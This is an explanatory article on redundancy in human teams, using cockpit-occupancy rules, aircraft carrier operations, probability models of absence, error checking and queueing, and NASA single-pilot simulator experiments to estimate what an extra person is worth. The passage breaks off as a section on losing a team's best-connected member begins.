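# Redundancy in human teams and performance under failure

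## What redundancy in a team is, and why it looks like waste

Redundancy in a team means having more people, or more overlap between their roles, than the work needs when nothing is wrong. The idea comes from engineering, where designers add a second pump or brake circuit so that one breakdown does not stop the machine. Students of public administration, aviation and the military applied it to people. It now also matters in human oversight of AI, where people approve, watch, correct or stop what an AI system does. Redundancy is useful during a disruption, which is an event that takes away a person, a tool or a communication link, or suddenly raises demand. The rest of the time, it looks like an unnecessary expense.

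An airliner in cruise shows both sides of this. On 17 February 2024 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was over Spain with 205 people on board when the captain went to the lavatory. Thirty-six seconds after the cockpit door closed, the co-pilot had a seizure. The Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), the official Spanish inquiry, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next. Within 46 seconds the co-pilot had switched off one flight control computer and pushed a rudder pedal with 488 newtons of force. A push of 450 to 500 newtons can disconnect the autopilot if the pedal travels far enough, but the autopilot stayed on. An air traffic controller called three times and got no answer. The captain came back after eight minutes, tried the ordinary door procedure several times and then used the emergency code. By the time he got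 in, the aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with nobody supervising it. He diverted to Madrid and landed safely.

Lufthansa had once required a member of the cabin crew to stay in the cockpit whenever one pilot left, until that pilot returned. The airline dropped the rule after concluding that it did not make flights safer. The Spanish investigators disagreed, saying that a second person could have spotted the seizure quickly, alerted the crew and opened the door.

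In 2015, after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, the EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it left the decision to each airline's own risk assessment. In May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored the original recommendation. The second person only has to work the door, avoid distracting the pilot, and know when and how to raise the alarm. A flight attendant with a year's experience at the airline qualifies. On nearly every flight, that attendant will spend a few minutes in the cockpit doing nothing of note while there is work to do in the cabin.

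### Four forms of redundancy

The flight attendant is a spare person on standby. Other kinds of redundancy protect a team from different things, though people often talk as if standby were the only kind.

| Form | What it is | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Spare person on standby | Someone whose job, for now, is to be available | Absence: a colleague falls ill, falls asleep or cannot get back |
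| Second check | A repeat inspection of the same item or decision by another person or system | Error |
| Overlapping roles | An arrangement in which people in more than one role can do at least some of the tasks | An unexpected task, or a familiar one whose usual owner is busy |
| Slack spread over everyone | Staff time that ordinary work leaves free | A surge in demand |

An aircraft carrier uses most of these at once. *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) follows two American carriers through training and deployment. The cables that stop a landing aircraft run to four engines, and the crew must set each engine for the weight and speed of the incoming plane. As a second check, they repeat the settings in two places, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings,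 which required about a million separate settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft due to a setting error.

The ship's combat centre, by contrast, has no duplicate room, but each of its tasks has a backup elsewhere on the carrier or on another ship in the group. Officers change jobs often and train constantly, so most of them could do several tasks besides their own. This preparation is usually called cross-training, which means teaching team members enough of each other's work to understand it or take it over. Bunks are scarce and the navy cannot simply add people, so some units also run below capacity and can absorb the work of a unit that fails. Rochlin and colleagues call this form of slack "stressing the survivor".

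The carrier record is weaker evidence than a million good settings might suggest, because nobody ran a carrier without the listeners for comparison. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate for a high-risk activity, and that a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert flights when conditions turn bad. Some of the safety may come from being able to do this.

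Confusing the forms of redundancy leads people to choose the wrong one. A second checker doesn't help in a surge, because checking adds work when time is shortest. Slack alone doesn't catch errors, because even unhurried people can make mistakes that nobody else sees if they work separately. Cross-trained colleagues can cover for a missing person only if they have time to spare; otherwise their own work goes undone. One person may also provide several forms at once. A second pilot monitors the first, can fly the aircraft alone, and takes half the load when something breaks, so an employer who removes that pilot to save a salary loses all three protections.

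A backup can also fail from the same cause as the person or system it backs up, as when both pilots eat the same bad meal. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A checker who has seen a colleague's answer may repeat the colleague's mistake. A blind check, in which the second checker doesn't know what the first concluded, is meant to prevent this. People also tend to put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which is called social loafing.

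### Why the figures miss the benefit

Suppose five people do work that four could manage on an ordinary day. When the fifth leaves, output per head rises by 25 per cent and stays there until something goes wrong. Cost per case falls, and a larger share of paid time goes to visible work. The employer saves money every month, while any resulting loss would come in a rare event, possibly years later and under another manager.

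Pilots are rarely incapacitated while alone in the cockpit. The Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission cites an estimate of about 0.25 seizures a year among 10,000 pilots, or one every four years. If a pilot is alone for, say, a twentieth of the flight, an airline with 10,000 pilots would wait about eighty years, on average, for a seizure to happen while a pilot is alone. Heart and stomach problems can also incapacitate pilots, so the wait for any such incapacitation is shorter. Even so, an airline that searches its own records for evidence that the two-person rule helps will probably find none, whether or not the rule works.

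When redundancy works, there is little to record. The Spanish investigators found three earlier cases in a European database in which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and pushed on the controls, twice disconnecting the autopilot. Both pilots were in the cockpit each time, and the healthy one took over at once. In a larger set of Australian data that the investigators cite, most incapacitations took the pilot off duty for the rest of the flight but generally had minimal effect on the flight because another pilot was there.

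Having a backup distorts estimates of the risk it protects against. The US Federal Aviation Administration puts the probability that a pilot's incapacitation ends in an accident at 0.04, from a study of American airline pilots. Those airlines fly with two pilots, so 0.04 is the risk with a second pilot present. The risk without one could be far higher. The low figure therefore doesn't show that incapacitation is a small problem or that the second pilot is unnecessary.

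People who look idle also get given other tasks. The Norwegian Maritime Authority says that Norwegian ships should as a rule have two people on the bridge, day and night. Its list of groundings from a year's accident reports includes one in which the master fell asleep on watch while the lookout was away cleaning the mess or galley. *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025), by the Marine Safety Investigation Unit, describes how a cargo vessel nearly ran aground in October 2024. The chief officer had sent a seaman off on a routine safety check and then fell asleep while seated on the bridge.

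Record-keeping makes redundancy look even more wasteful, because organisations investigate errors more readily than rescues. "As long as everything's working, you don't need a pilot," the aviation safety researcher Pritchett said in a Penn State interview, before urging her field to study what people contribute to safety as well as what they get wrong. Competition also pushes companies to cut redundancy. In *The Security Value of Inefficiency*, Schneier argues that companies can afford safety margins such as fire escapes and lifeboats as long as no rival can drop them and undercut everyone else, so he wants governments to hold all companies to the same rule.

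None of this shows that any particular spare post is worth its cost. A manager can use the same argument to defend a useless job, claiming that it prevents disasters, because nobody can see the disasters that didn't happen. EASA describes the likelihood of pilot incapacitation or a deliberate act as very low. Its advice is not binding, and an airline may do without the second person if it can demonstrate equal safety by other means. EASA also considers the effect on the cabin. It wants senior attendants to stay there in case of an emergency, and it exempts flights with fewer than two cabin crew.

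### Landau's defence of duplication

Martin Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, made the general argument for tolerating overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The paper opens with an emergency landing on a flight Landau took. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, and the pilot explained afterwards that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. He had no spare rudder, but other controls could do part of its work. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and credited its adaptability as well as its reliability to that redundancy.

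Landau was criticising a doctrine of efficiency that treated redundancy in a government department as waste. Its principles were standard in textbooks by the 1940s, and Herbert Simon (1946) set them out in *The Proverbs of Administration* in order to criticise them. According to these principles, efficiency rises, for instance, when each manager supervises only a few people, and when an organisation groups its workers by purpose, process, clientele or place. On a chart drawn that way, two units doing the same job look like a mistake. Landau summarised the ideal as units "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022).

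A system with only one of each unit works only when every unit works. Acquisition Talk, a blog on defence procurement, gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The whole process succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time (0.99^100). If each step has a backup that is equally reliable and fails independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The process then succeeds about 99 per cent of the time (0.9999^100), so doubling the parts cuts the failure rate from about 63 per cent to about 1 per cent.

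Landau took the principle from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. In Landau's phrase, "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability". Jonathan Bendor illustrates this with car brakes, in an example quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If one brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. Each extra circuit adds the same number of parts but divides the chance of total failure by ten. This holds only if the circuits fail independently, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later objected that people, unlike brake circuits, know they have a backup and may relax.

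Landau also argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). A lone unit following a single plan has nothing to compare its results with. Landau therefore wanted agencies facing uncertain problems to run several strategies separately and at the same time, as in an experiment. Acquisition Talk gives rocket launches as an example. The US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million a launch on average and, by the blog's account, learned that a launch could cost under $100 million only when SpaceX arrived as a rival.

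The same post criticizes the budgeting system that Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon because it was used to root out duplicate projects. A reader replied that McNamara's analysts had also backed the nuclear triad, three separate means of delivering nuclear weapons, because they judged that much assurance necessary. The reply is fair, since efficiency analysis can accommodate redundancy once somebody has estimated how much harm a failure would do. Landau made no such estimate. He argued from engineering and logic, and left open how much duplication any given office should have.

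The doctrine has persisted in politics. *The Duplication Refrain* (2011), published in Government Executive, a magazine for American federal managers, described "duplication and overlap" as a standard argument for cutting government, but doubted that eliminating them entirely would do much for the public finances.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) conclude in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, from earlier research on group size, that adding people brings diminishing returns and can even make a group perform worse, because extra people cost money, need coordinating and may each feel less responsible for the result. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the most expensive and least effective ways to make a system safe, well behind removing the hazard or simplifying the work.

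### The decisions to make, in order

Anyone staffing a team, or judging a proposal to shrink one, can make these decisions in this order. The early decisions often determine the later ones.

1. Name the failure the team has to survive: a missing person, an undetected error, an unfamiliar task or a surge in demand.
2. Ask whether a change to the work would remove that failure more cheaply than another person would.
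3. If not, estimate what the protection is worth, from how often the failure occurs, how much it costs, and how likely an extra person is to prevent it.
4. Choose the form of redundancy that fits the failure, and the number of people it takes.
5. Decide who must be able to do whose work, and give them the time and practice to do it.
6. Where the protection is a second check, decide how to keep the checker attentive and independent of the first person.
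7. Before cutting a post, list every form of redundancy its holder supplies, including those outside the job description, and find out how the team copes without that person on a bad day.
8. Where an AI system does part of the work, decide who can stop it, and whether another AI system could take the place of a second human.

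## How to estimate what an extra person is worth

A manager can use simple probability to roughly estimate what an extra person is worth, an estimate Landau did not make. The calculation has to fit the type of failure, so absence, error and a surge in demand each need a different one.

### Absence

An illustrative job needs four people every day. Each person is absent 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With four on the roster, everyone turns up with probability 0.95^4, or 81.5 per cent, so the team is short 18.5 per cent of the time.

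With five on the roster, the team is short only when at least two people are away. The chance that nobody is away is 0.95^5, or 77.4 per cent. The chance that exactly one is away is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4, or a little under 20.4 per cent. That leaves a 2.3 per cent chance that the team is short.

| People on the roster | Share of time short | Days short in a 250-day year | Short days the last person prevents |
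|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 46 | – |
| 5 | 2.3% | 6 | 41 |
| 6 | 0.2% | about half a day | 5 |

The fifth person prevents eight times as many short-staffed days as the sixth. The benefit of each added person typically shrinks like this, so one more always makes the team safer, but often not by enough to justify the hire.

The weak assumption is that absences are independent, because flu, school holidays and train strikes keep several people away together. Suppose the absence rate still averages 5 per cent, but is 4 per cent on most days and 24 per cent on one day in twenty. A team of five is then short 3.1 per cent of the time, not much worse than before. A team of six is short 0.9 per cent of the time, four times the figure in the table. The more spare people a team has, the more its remaining risk comes from days when many people are absent together.

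All five people turn up on 77 per cent of days, and the job needs only four of them. The cost of the fifth person depends on what else they can do on those days. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish two arrangements that military planners tend to treat as one. In "true redundancy" the employer can use only the best result, as with parallel communication lines when a message has to arrive just once. In "expanded capacity" the employer can use everything the units produce, as when the United States went from five armoured divisions to 16 during the Second World War. A fifth claims handler who settles extra claims on full days is expanded capacity, so the employer should subtract the value of those claims from the salary when working out what the post costs. There is nothing to subtract for a flight attendant guarding a cockpit door, because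 the attendant produces nothing extra.

### Missed errors

As with the brake circuits, if checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are unconnected, two together will miss 1 per cent and three will miss 0.1 per cent. But real checkers often read the same misleading document, have the same training and tire at the same hour, so some of their misses coincide.

Engineers deal with this by splitting the failures into two groups. Let p be the rate at which one checker misses errors, and b the share of those misses that come from a cause common to both checkers. The common cause defeats both at once, with probability bp. Otherwise each must miss the error separately, with probability (1 − b)p each. To a close approximation when p is small:

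joint miss rate = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

With p at 10 per cent and an illustrative b of 0.2, the joint miss rate is 2 per cent plus 0.64 per cent, or about 2.6 per cent. That is more than two and a half times the rate for independent checkers, and the common cause accounts for about three-quarters of the joint misses.

A third checker with the same weakness changes the square to a cube and lowers the rate only to about 2.1 per cent. Adding more checkers can never get it below 2 per cent, because the term bp doesn't depend on the number of checkers. Halving b to 0.1 while keeping two checkers lowers the rate to 1.8 per cent, which is better than adding the third checker and may not require another salary. Once b passes about 0.09, three checkers miss more errors than two fully independent ones would.

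One way to lower b is to use checkers who work differently from each other. Blanken and Lepore give the example of German air defence in the Second World War, which combined fighter aircraft with anti-aircraft guns. A shortage of aviation fuel would ground the fighters but leave the guns firing. In an office, one person might check an invoice against the contract while another checks it against the delivery record.

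The difficulty is finding b. The nuclear industry has worked on a similar problem for decades, using a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). THERP estimates how much more likely an operator is to fail at one action after an earlier action has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five standard equations are all versions of a single one:

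chance of a second failure after a first = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is the chance of the second failure if the two failures are independent, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The table applies the equations to two checkers who each miss 10 per cent of errors.

| THERP level | Degree of dependence | Second checker misses, given that the first did | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
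| Low | 5% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 50% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The illustrative b of 0.2 falls between the moderate and high levels. According to Yang and Park, the 1983 THERP handbook gave no documented basis for its levels of 5, 14.3 and 50 per cent, and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

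Yang and Park have begun to estimate the values from experiments. They used records of students raising a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent power, because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For each pair of steps, they counted how many of the students who failed the first also failed the second. Across eight pairs, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's moderate level.

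I would not put those figures into a staffing plan.<br>

Only 12 to 16 students performed each pair of steps, and one of the 100 per cent estimates rests on a single student who failed two adjacent steps. In all eight pairs, at least one student failed both steps. A pair with no double failures would have scored zero, so these eight may overstate how dependent actions usually are. The same student also performed both steps, and failures by two different people might be less closely linked. In a preliminary finding, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different areas of the display.

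Under newer guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the analyst first identifies what connects the two errors, then checks whether they are independent or completely dependent, and estimates a probability only for the cases in between. A manager can do the same by listing what two checkers share, then trying several values of b. With b at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the joint miss rate is 1.8, 2.6 and 5.3 per cent. If the decision to hire changes within that range, it is worth giving both checkers a batch of items with known errors and counting the errors that both miss.

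The formula also holds p fixed as the team grows, which ignores social loafing. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work on redundancy for taking behaviour as given, and built a model in which agents choose their own effort. If a lone checker has a miss rate of 10 per cent, two independent checkers do worse than one only if each one's miss rate rises above about 32 per cent. Adding a third checker to two who each miss 10 per cent makes the team worse if each one's miss rate rises above about 22 per cent. Experiments on social loafing have measured how much people reduce their effort.

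Sagan applied this worry to guards at nuclear sites, arguing that more guards could mean less security. Guards might share a weakness, leave the work to each other, or take more risks because they feel protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that adding guards could still help substantially. Under the thresholds of 32 and 22 per cent, Bunn has the stronger case on the second guard, and Sagan's case improves for later ones.

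### Surges in demand

Queueing theory explains why a team that copes well at 80 per cent busy can be overwhelmed at 95. In the simplest model, one person handles jobs that arrive at random and take a random amount of time. If u is the share of time the person is busy, the average number of jobs waiting or in progress is u/(1 − u). This is 4 jobs at 80 per cent (0.8/0.2) and 19 at 95 per cent (0.95/0.05).

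If a job takes half an hour on average, the average time from arrival to completion rises from two and a half hours to ten, even though the person does only about a fifth more work. The person needs spare time to catch up after a cluster of arrivals, and someone who is busy 95 per cent of the time has very little.

Adding a person to a larger team can also shorten waits considerably. Suppose ten people share one queue of half-hour jobs and are each busy 95 per cent of the time. A job waits about 50 minutes on average. With an eleventh person and the same demand, the wait falls to about 11 minutes. If one person worked alone on such jobs and was also busy 95 per cent of the time, the average wait would be nine and a half hours. This is a good reason to pool work before hiring, provided the people in the pool can do each other's jobs.

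The model assumes that workers never fall ill, speed up under pressure or make more mistakes when rushed, that customers never give up, and that no job is more urgent than another. It also leaves out appointments, which smooth arrivals and shorten queues, and events such as a storm or a product recall, which bring in many jobs at once. The formula gives a long-run average at a steady level of demand. When work arrives faster than the team can do it, u exceeds 1 and no such average exists.

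For a surge of that kind, calculating the backlog works better. Suppose a team can finish 10 cases a day and normally receives 8. If it receives 14 a day for five days, it builds up a backlog of 20. Once demand returns to normal, the team clears 2 a day and needs ten days to recover. With a fifth more capacity, or 12 cases a day, the backlog would reach only 10 and the team would clear it in two and a half days, a quarter of the time.

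### When more approvals mean more refusals

In Landau's engineering examples, a part such as a brake or rudder fails in one way, by not working. A person who approves things can fail in two ways, by approving something bad or refusing something good. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error (type I and type II in statistics) and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle. For NASA, the two errors are launching an unsafe shuttle and grounding a safe one.

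How an organisation combines its reviewers determines which error an extra person reduces. In a serial arrangement every reviewer must approve a proposal, while in a parallel arrangement one approval is enough. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 10 per cent of bad proposals and refuses 10 per cent of good ones.

| Rule | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
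| Both of two must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two may approve | 19% | 1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The second veto cuts the rate of wrong approvals among bad proposals by nine percentage points and raises the rate of wrong refusals among good ones by the same amount. Its value depends on how many proposals are bad. If 50 in every 1,000 are, the second veto prevents 4.5 wrong approvals and causes 85.5 wrong refusals. It is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, before counting the reviewer's salary or the delay. If two reviewers each take two days and work one after the other, everybody waits four days for a decision.

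A majority rule with three reviewers reduces both errors but adds another salary. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* assumes that individuals are fallible, analyses the whole range of structures between centralised hierarchies and decentralised "polyarchies", and proves which arrangements of decision-makers are most reliable.

Wrong refusals are easy to ignore because their victims are often hard to identify. Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* compares NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the FDA's handling of new AIDS therapies. Politicians tell such agencies to prevent major accidents without holding back important technologies. Requiring another signature on a drug approval may keep a dangerous drug off the market, but it may also keep an effective one from dying patients.

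### Break-even

To decide on a post, put its benefit and its cost in the same units. Keep the post if:

yearly probability of the disruption × loss the person would avoid > yearly cost of the post

The loss avoided is the loss from a failure multiplied by the chance that the extra person prevents it. If a failure would cost $10 million and the person would prevent it half the time, the loss avoided is $5 million. A post costing $120,000 a year then breaks even if the yearly probability of failure is 2.4 per cent, or about once in 42 years. If the person also does $48,000 of other useful work a year, the net cost is $72,000 and the break-even probability falls to 1.4 per cent.

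For common failures, a manager can get the numbers from ordinary records. In the absence example, the fifth person prevents about 41 short days a year, so a $120,000 post pays for itself if a short day costs more than about $2,900. The sixth person prevents five, so the post pays for itself only if a short day costs nearly $24,000. When one person provides several kinds of protection, the benefits add up, but each hour counts only once, because someone covering for a sick colleague may have no time that day to act as a second checker.

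The probability of a rare failure is much harder to estimate. Suppose an organisation has gone twenty years without a particular kind of disaster. If the true probability were 2.4 per cent a year, it would still have a 62 per cent chance of going that long without one. Even a yearly probability of nearly 14 per cent would produce twenty years without a disaster about one time in twenty. To rule out a yearly probability of 2.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the organisation would need over 120 years without a disaster.

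In an appendix to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA for treating earlier safe flights as evidence that known problems were acceptable. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. A break-even calculation for an extra person depends on the chance of failure, so when estimates of that chance differ a thousandfold, the calculation can justify almost any staffing level.

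The size of the loss is uncertain as well, because the worst outcomes are the rarest and the most expensive. If the loss avoided could be anywhere from $1 million to $20 million, the break-even probability for the same $120,000 post runs from 12 per cent down to 0.6 per cent. It helps to calculate the break-even probability first and then ask people who know the work whether the real probability is clearly above or below it. Records pooled from many similar organisations can narrow the range, as they did for pilots' seizures, and so can near misses, which are more common than disasters.

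An average loss also understates what protection is worth to an organisation that could not survive the event. A firm with $3 million in reserves has good reason to pay more than the break-even price to avoid a $5 million loss, just as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average claim. But the same money might buy more safety elsewhere. Marais, Dulac and Leveson note that designers can reduce wiring errors with colour coding and with connectors that fit only one way. If those changes cost $10,000 once, a second person who checks the wiring for $120,000 a year has to justify that cost by catching the few errors that remain.

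## How many people a team needs: experiments that remove someone

A break-even calculation needs a figure for how much worse a team would do without the extra person. The most direct way to get one is to remove someone and measure how the team performs, including when something goes wrong. Few researchers have done this. The most detailed work comes from airline cockpits, where employers could save a lot of money by dropping from two pilots to one.

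### From two pilots to one

Airliners used to carry bigger crews. The de Havilland Comet of 1952 had two pilots, a flight engineer and a radio operator who also navigated, according to ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019). The Boeing 747-300 of 1983 needed a crew of three, and the Airbus A350 of 2015 needs two. The main reason for wanting a single pilot was originally financial, and a possible pilot shortage is now another reason.

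Larger flight crews have not always been safer, according to *Single Pilot Commercial Operations*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology. Better technology, and a better understanding of how people use it, allowed each earlier cut in crew size by letting designers redistribute the work among fewer people.

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested what happens when the person goes and the cockpit stays the same. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines, paired into 18 crews, spent two days in a Boeing 737-800 simulator flying from Denver to Albuquerque. The researchers compared three arrangements:

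- **Two pilots.** Both were at work throughout.
- **Reduced crew.** The captain rested in his seat, cut off from the sights and sounds of the flight, and could rejoin only after a two-minute delay.
- **Single pilot.** One pilot flew alone and nobody came to help.

*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises the overall results, which Bailey and colleagues published in 2017. On normal flights, pilots in the first two arrangements rated safety as completely acceptable or close to it. Pilots who flew alone, with no one to help if something went wrong, rated safety as unacceptable even on normal flights.

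The researchers then introduced six problems, including a fuel leak and false airspeed readings. Two of them show most clearly what the second pilot contributed.

Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe the more severe failure in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*. Both engine-driven generators failed at cruising altitude, and the backup generator was already out of service. The battery could run a few instruments for at least 30 minutes. The autopilot stopped working, only the left-hand pilot had a flight display, and the crew had to land at night in bad weather.

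*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, covers a milder case. A broken drive shaft disabled one generator, but an autopilot was still available. Six crews of each type faced each failure.

| Outcome | Two pilots | Reduced crew | Single pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Both generators failed* | | | |
| Diverted to the airport with the best weather | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
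| Ran off the side of the runway after landing | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| *Drive shaft failed* | | | |
| Used the correct checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

After the generators failed, the lone pilots decided where to land almost at once. All six chose Denver, where the cloud base was 500 feet, without looking for better weather nearby. The two-pilot crews took longer, but half of them found a better option in Grand Junction, where the cloud base was 10,000 feet and they could line up with the runway by eye.

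One of the lone pilots also landed without extending the flaps. He touched down at 200 knots instead of about 140, faster than the tyres are designed for. His aircraft was one of the two that left the runway, though both pilots steered back onto it before stopping. During the drive shaft failure, another lone pilot was so busy flying, talking to controllers and dealing with faults that he never opened a checklist. Every crew still landed safely with that failure.

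When both generators failed, having a second pilot did not help crews keep cabin pressure. Seventeen of the 18 crews lost it, and none of them understood that they had to restart an air-conditioning unit to get it back. This resembles a common-cause failure, because a second pilot adds no protection when both pilots have the same gap in their knowledge of the aircraft.

### How far to trust the numbers

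Six crews of each type is a very small sample. If six of the twelve two-pilot and single-pilot crews were going to find the right drive shaft checklist whatever their size, chance alone would split them four to two, or more unevenly, about 57 per cent of the time. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would have required about 35 crews of each type.

The Grand Junction result is harder to attribute to chance. If crew size made no difference and three of the 18 crews went there, all three would be two-pilot crews only about one time in 40. But the researchers compared crews on many measures, and a few large differences will appear by chance. The simulated controllers were also supposed to mention Grand Junction to any crew that asked about good weather, and on two early runs they did not. If they had, more crews might have gone there, including reduced ones.

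Individual pilots also varied a great deal. Etherington and colleagues report that a recently hired first officer gave some of the best performances and a captain with many flying hours gave the worst. With six crews in a group, one unusual pilot can noticeably shift the average.

Pilots' own ratings of safety differed more clearly. On a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable), lone pilots gave the generator failure an average of 4.8, while pilots with a colleague aboard gave it 3.0 or less. However, the pilots knew which arrangement they were flying, and they have an interest in airlines continuing to put two pilots on each flight.

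The experiment may overstate the value of the second pilot because the cockpit was built for two, and nobody had redesigned it for a smaller crew, as designers did before earlier crew cuts. But it may also understate that value because all six failures were in the aircraft. It did not test what happens when the lone pilot falls ill, which is the case where a second pilot matters most.

### A colleague who is two minutes away

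The reduced crews are the closest match to a spare person on standby. In the drive shaft failure, two-pilot crews and lone pilots both opened their first checklist after about 100 seconds. Reduced crews took about 240 seconds, because five of the six waited for the resting pilot. Of the extra 140 seconds or so, 120 were the delay built into the experiment, and about 20 were spent telling the returning pilot what had happened.

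The delay had worse consequences when both generators failed. On average, reduced crews opened the right checklist almost four minutes later than two-pilot crews. One reduced crew chose to fly to Santa Fe and took 48 minutes to land, on a battery that might have lasted only 30. Reduced crews also flew the final approach less accurately, even though both pilots had been working together for more than 20 minutes by then. The researchers could not explain why. In the other failures, crews worked normally once the resting pilot had rejoined.

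For a manager, this means an on-call colleague may be less useful than one in the room. The person on duty may put off the work until help arrives, then has to stop and explain the problem. How much this matters depends on how fast the situation gets worse. A four-minute delay is trivial in most offices, but not in an aircraft running on its battery.

### Europe's answer on flying with one pilot

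Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, for two to two and a half hours at a time. This is a smaller change than removing the second pilot, and it would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long routes. EASA commissioned research on whether the arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The research concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it would be.

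The regulator put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, and they did not meet it. This is a narrower finding than that flying with one pilot is dangerous. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) note in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that manufacturers had not given them details of the planned support systems, so they could not judge how well those systems would work.

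The researchers ran two simulator experiments, and the results did not all favour two pilots. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had been resting. But during a medical emergency in the cabin, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. Pilots who expected the emergency to get worse and called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited.

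Several of the remaining problems have little to do with flying skill:

- **Noticing illness.** An earlier simulation suggested that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues judged existing sensors less accurate than a human colleague. A flight attendant who looks in from time to time would probably notice drowsiness later than a pilot in the next seat.
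- **Waking up.** Earlier research shows that grogginess after sleep can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The pilots in the experiments found it hard to stay out of an emergency for a fixed recovery period, especially if they were the captain.
- **Needing the toilet.** A healthy pilot goes a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is about as long as the planned stretch alone. A lone pilot who cannot wait leaves the aircraft to a colleague who may be half awake.

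Replacing one of the second pilot's roles therefore leaves the others unfilled. An automatic system that kept the aircraft level after a pilot fainted would not catch a poor choice of airport. EASA wants airlines to try new cockpit technology with two pilots aboard first, and to consider removing one only if the technology proves useful there.

When a regulator or employer lets a team drop a person on certain conditions, somebody has to keep checking that the team meets them. Some smaller jets already fly with one pilot. For 40 years the FAA exempted Cessna Citation 500-series jets, roughly 1,250 aircraft, from needing a second pilot (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It withdrew the exemption in September 2026, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).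 A month later the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow such flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

### Losing the best-connected person

The NASA pilots knew from the start that they would fly alone, but teams often lose someone in the middle of a job, and that person may be the one everybody talks to. *How teams adapt to exogenous shocks* (Edgerton, Cranmer and Finomore, 2022) recreated this situation with 52 teams of eight students who already knew each other from university clubs.

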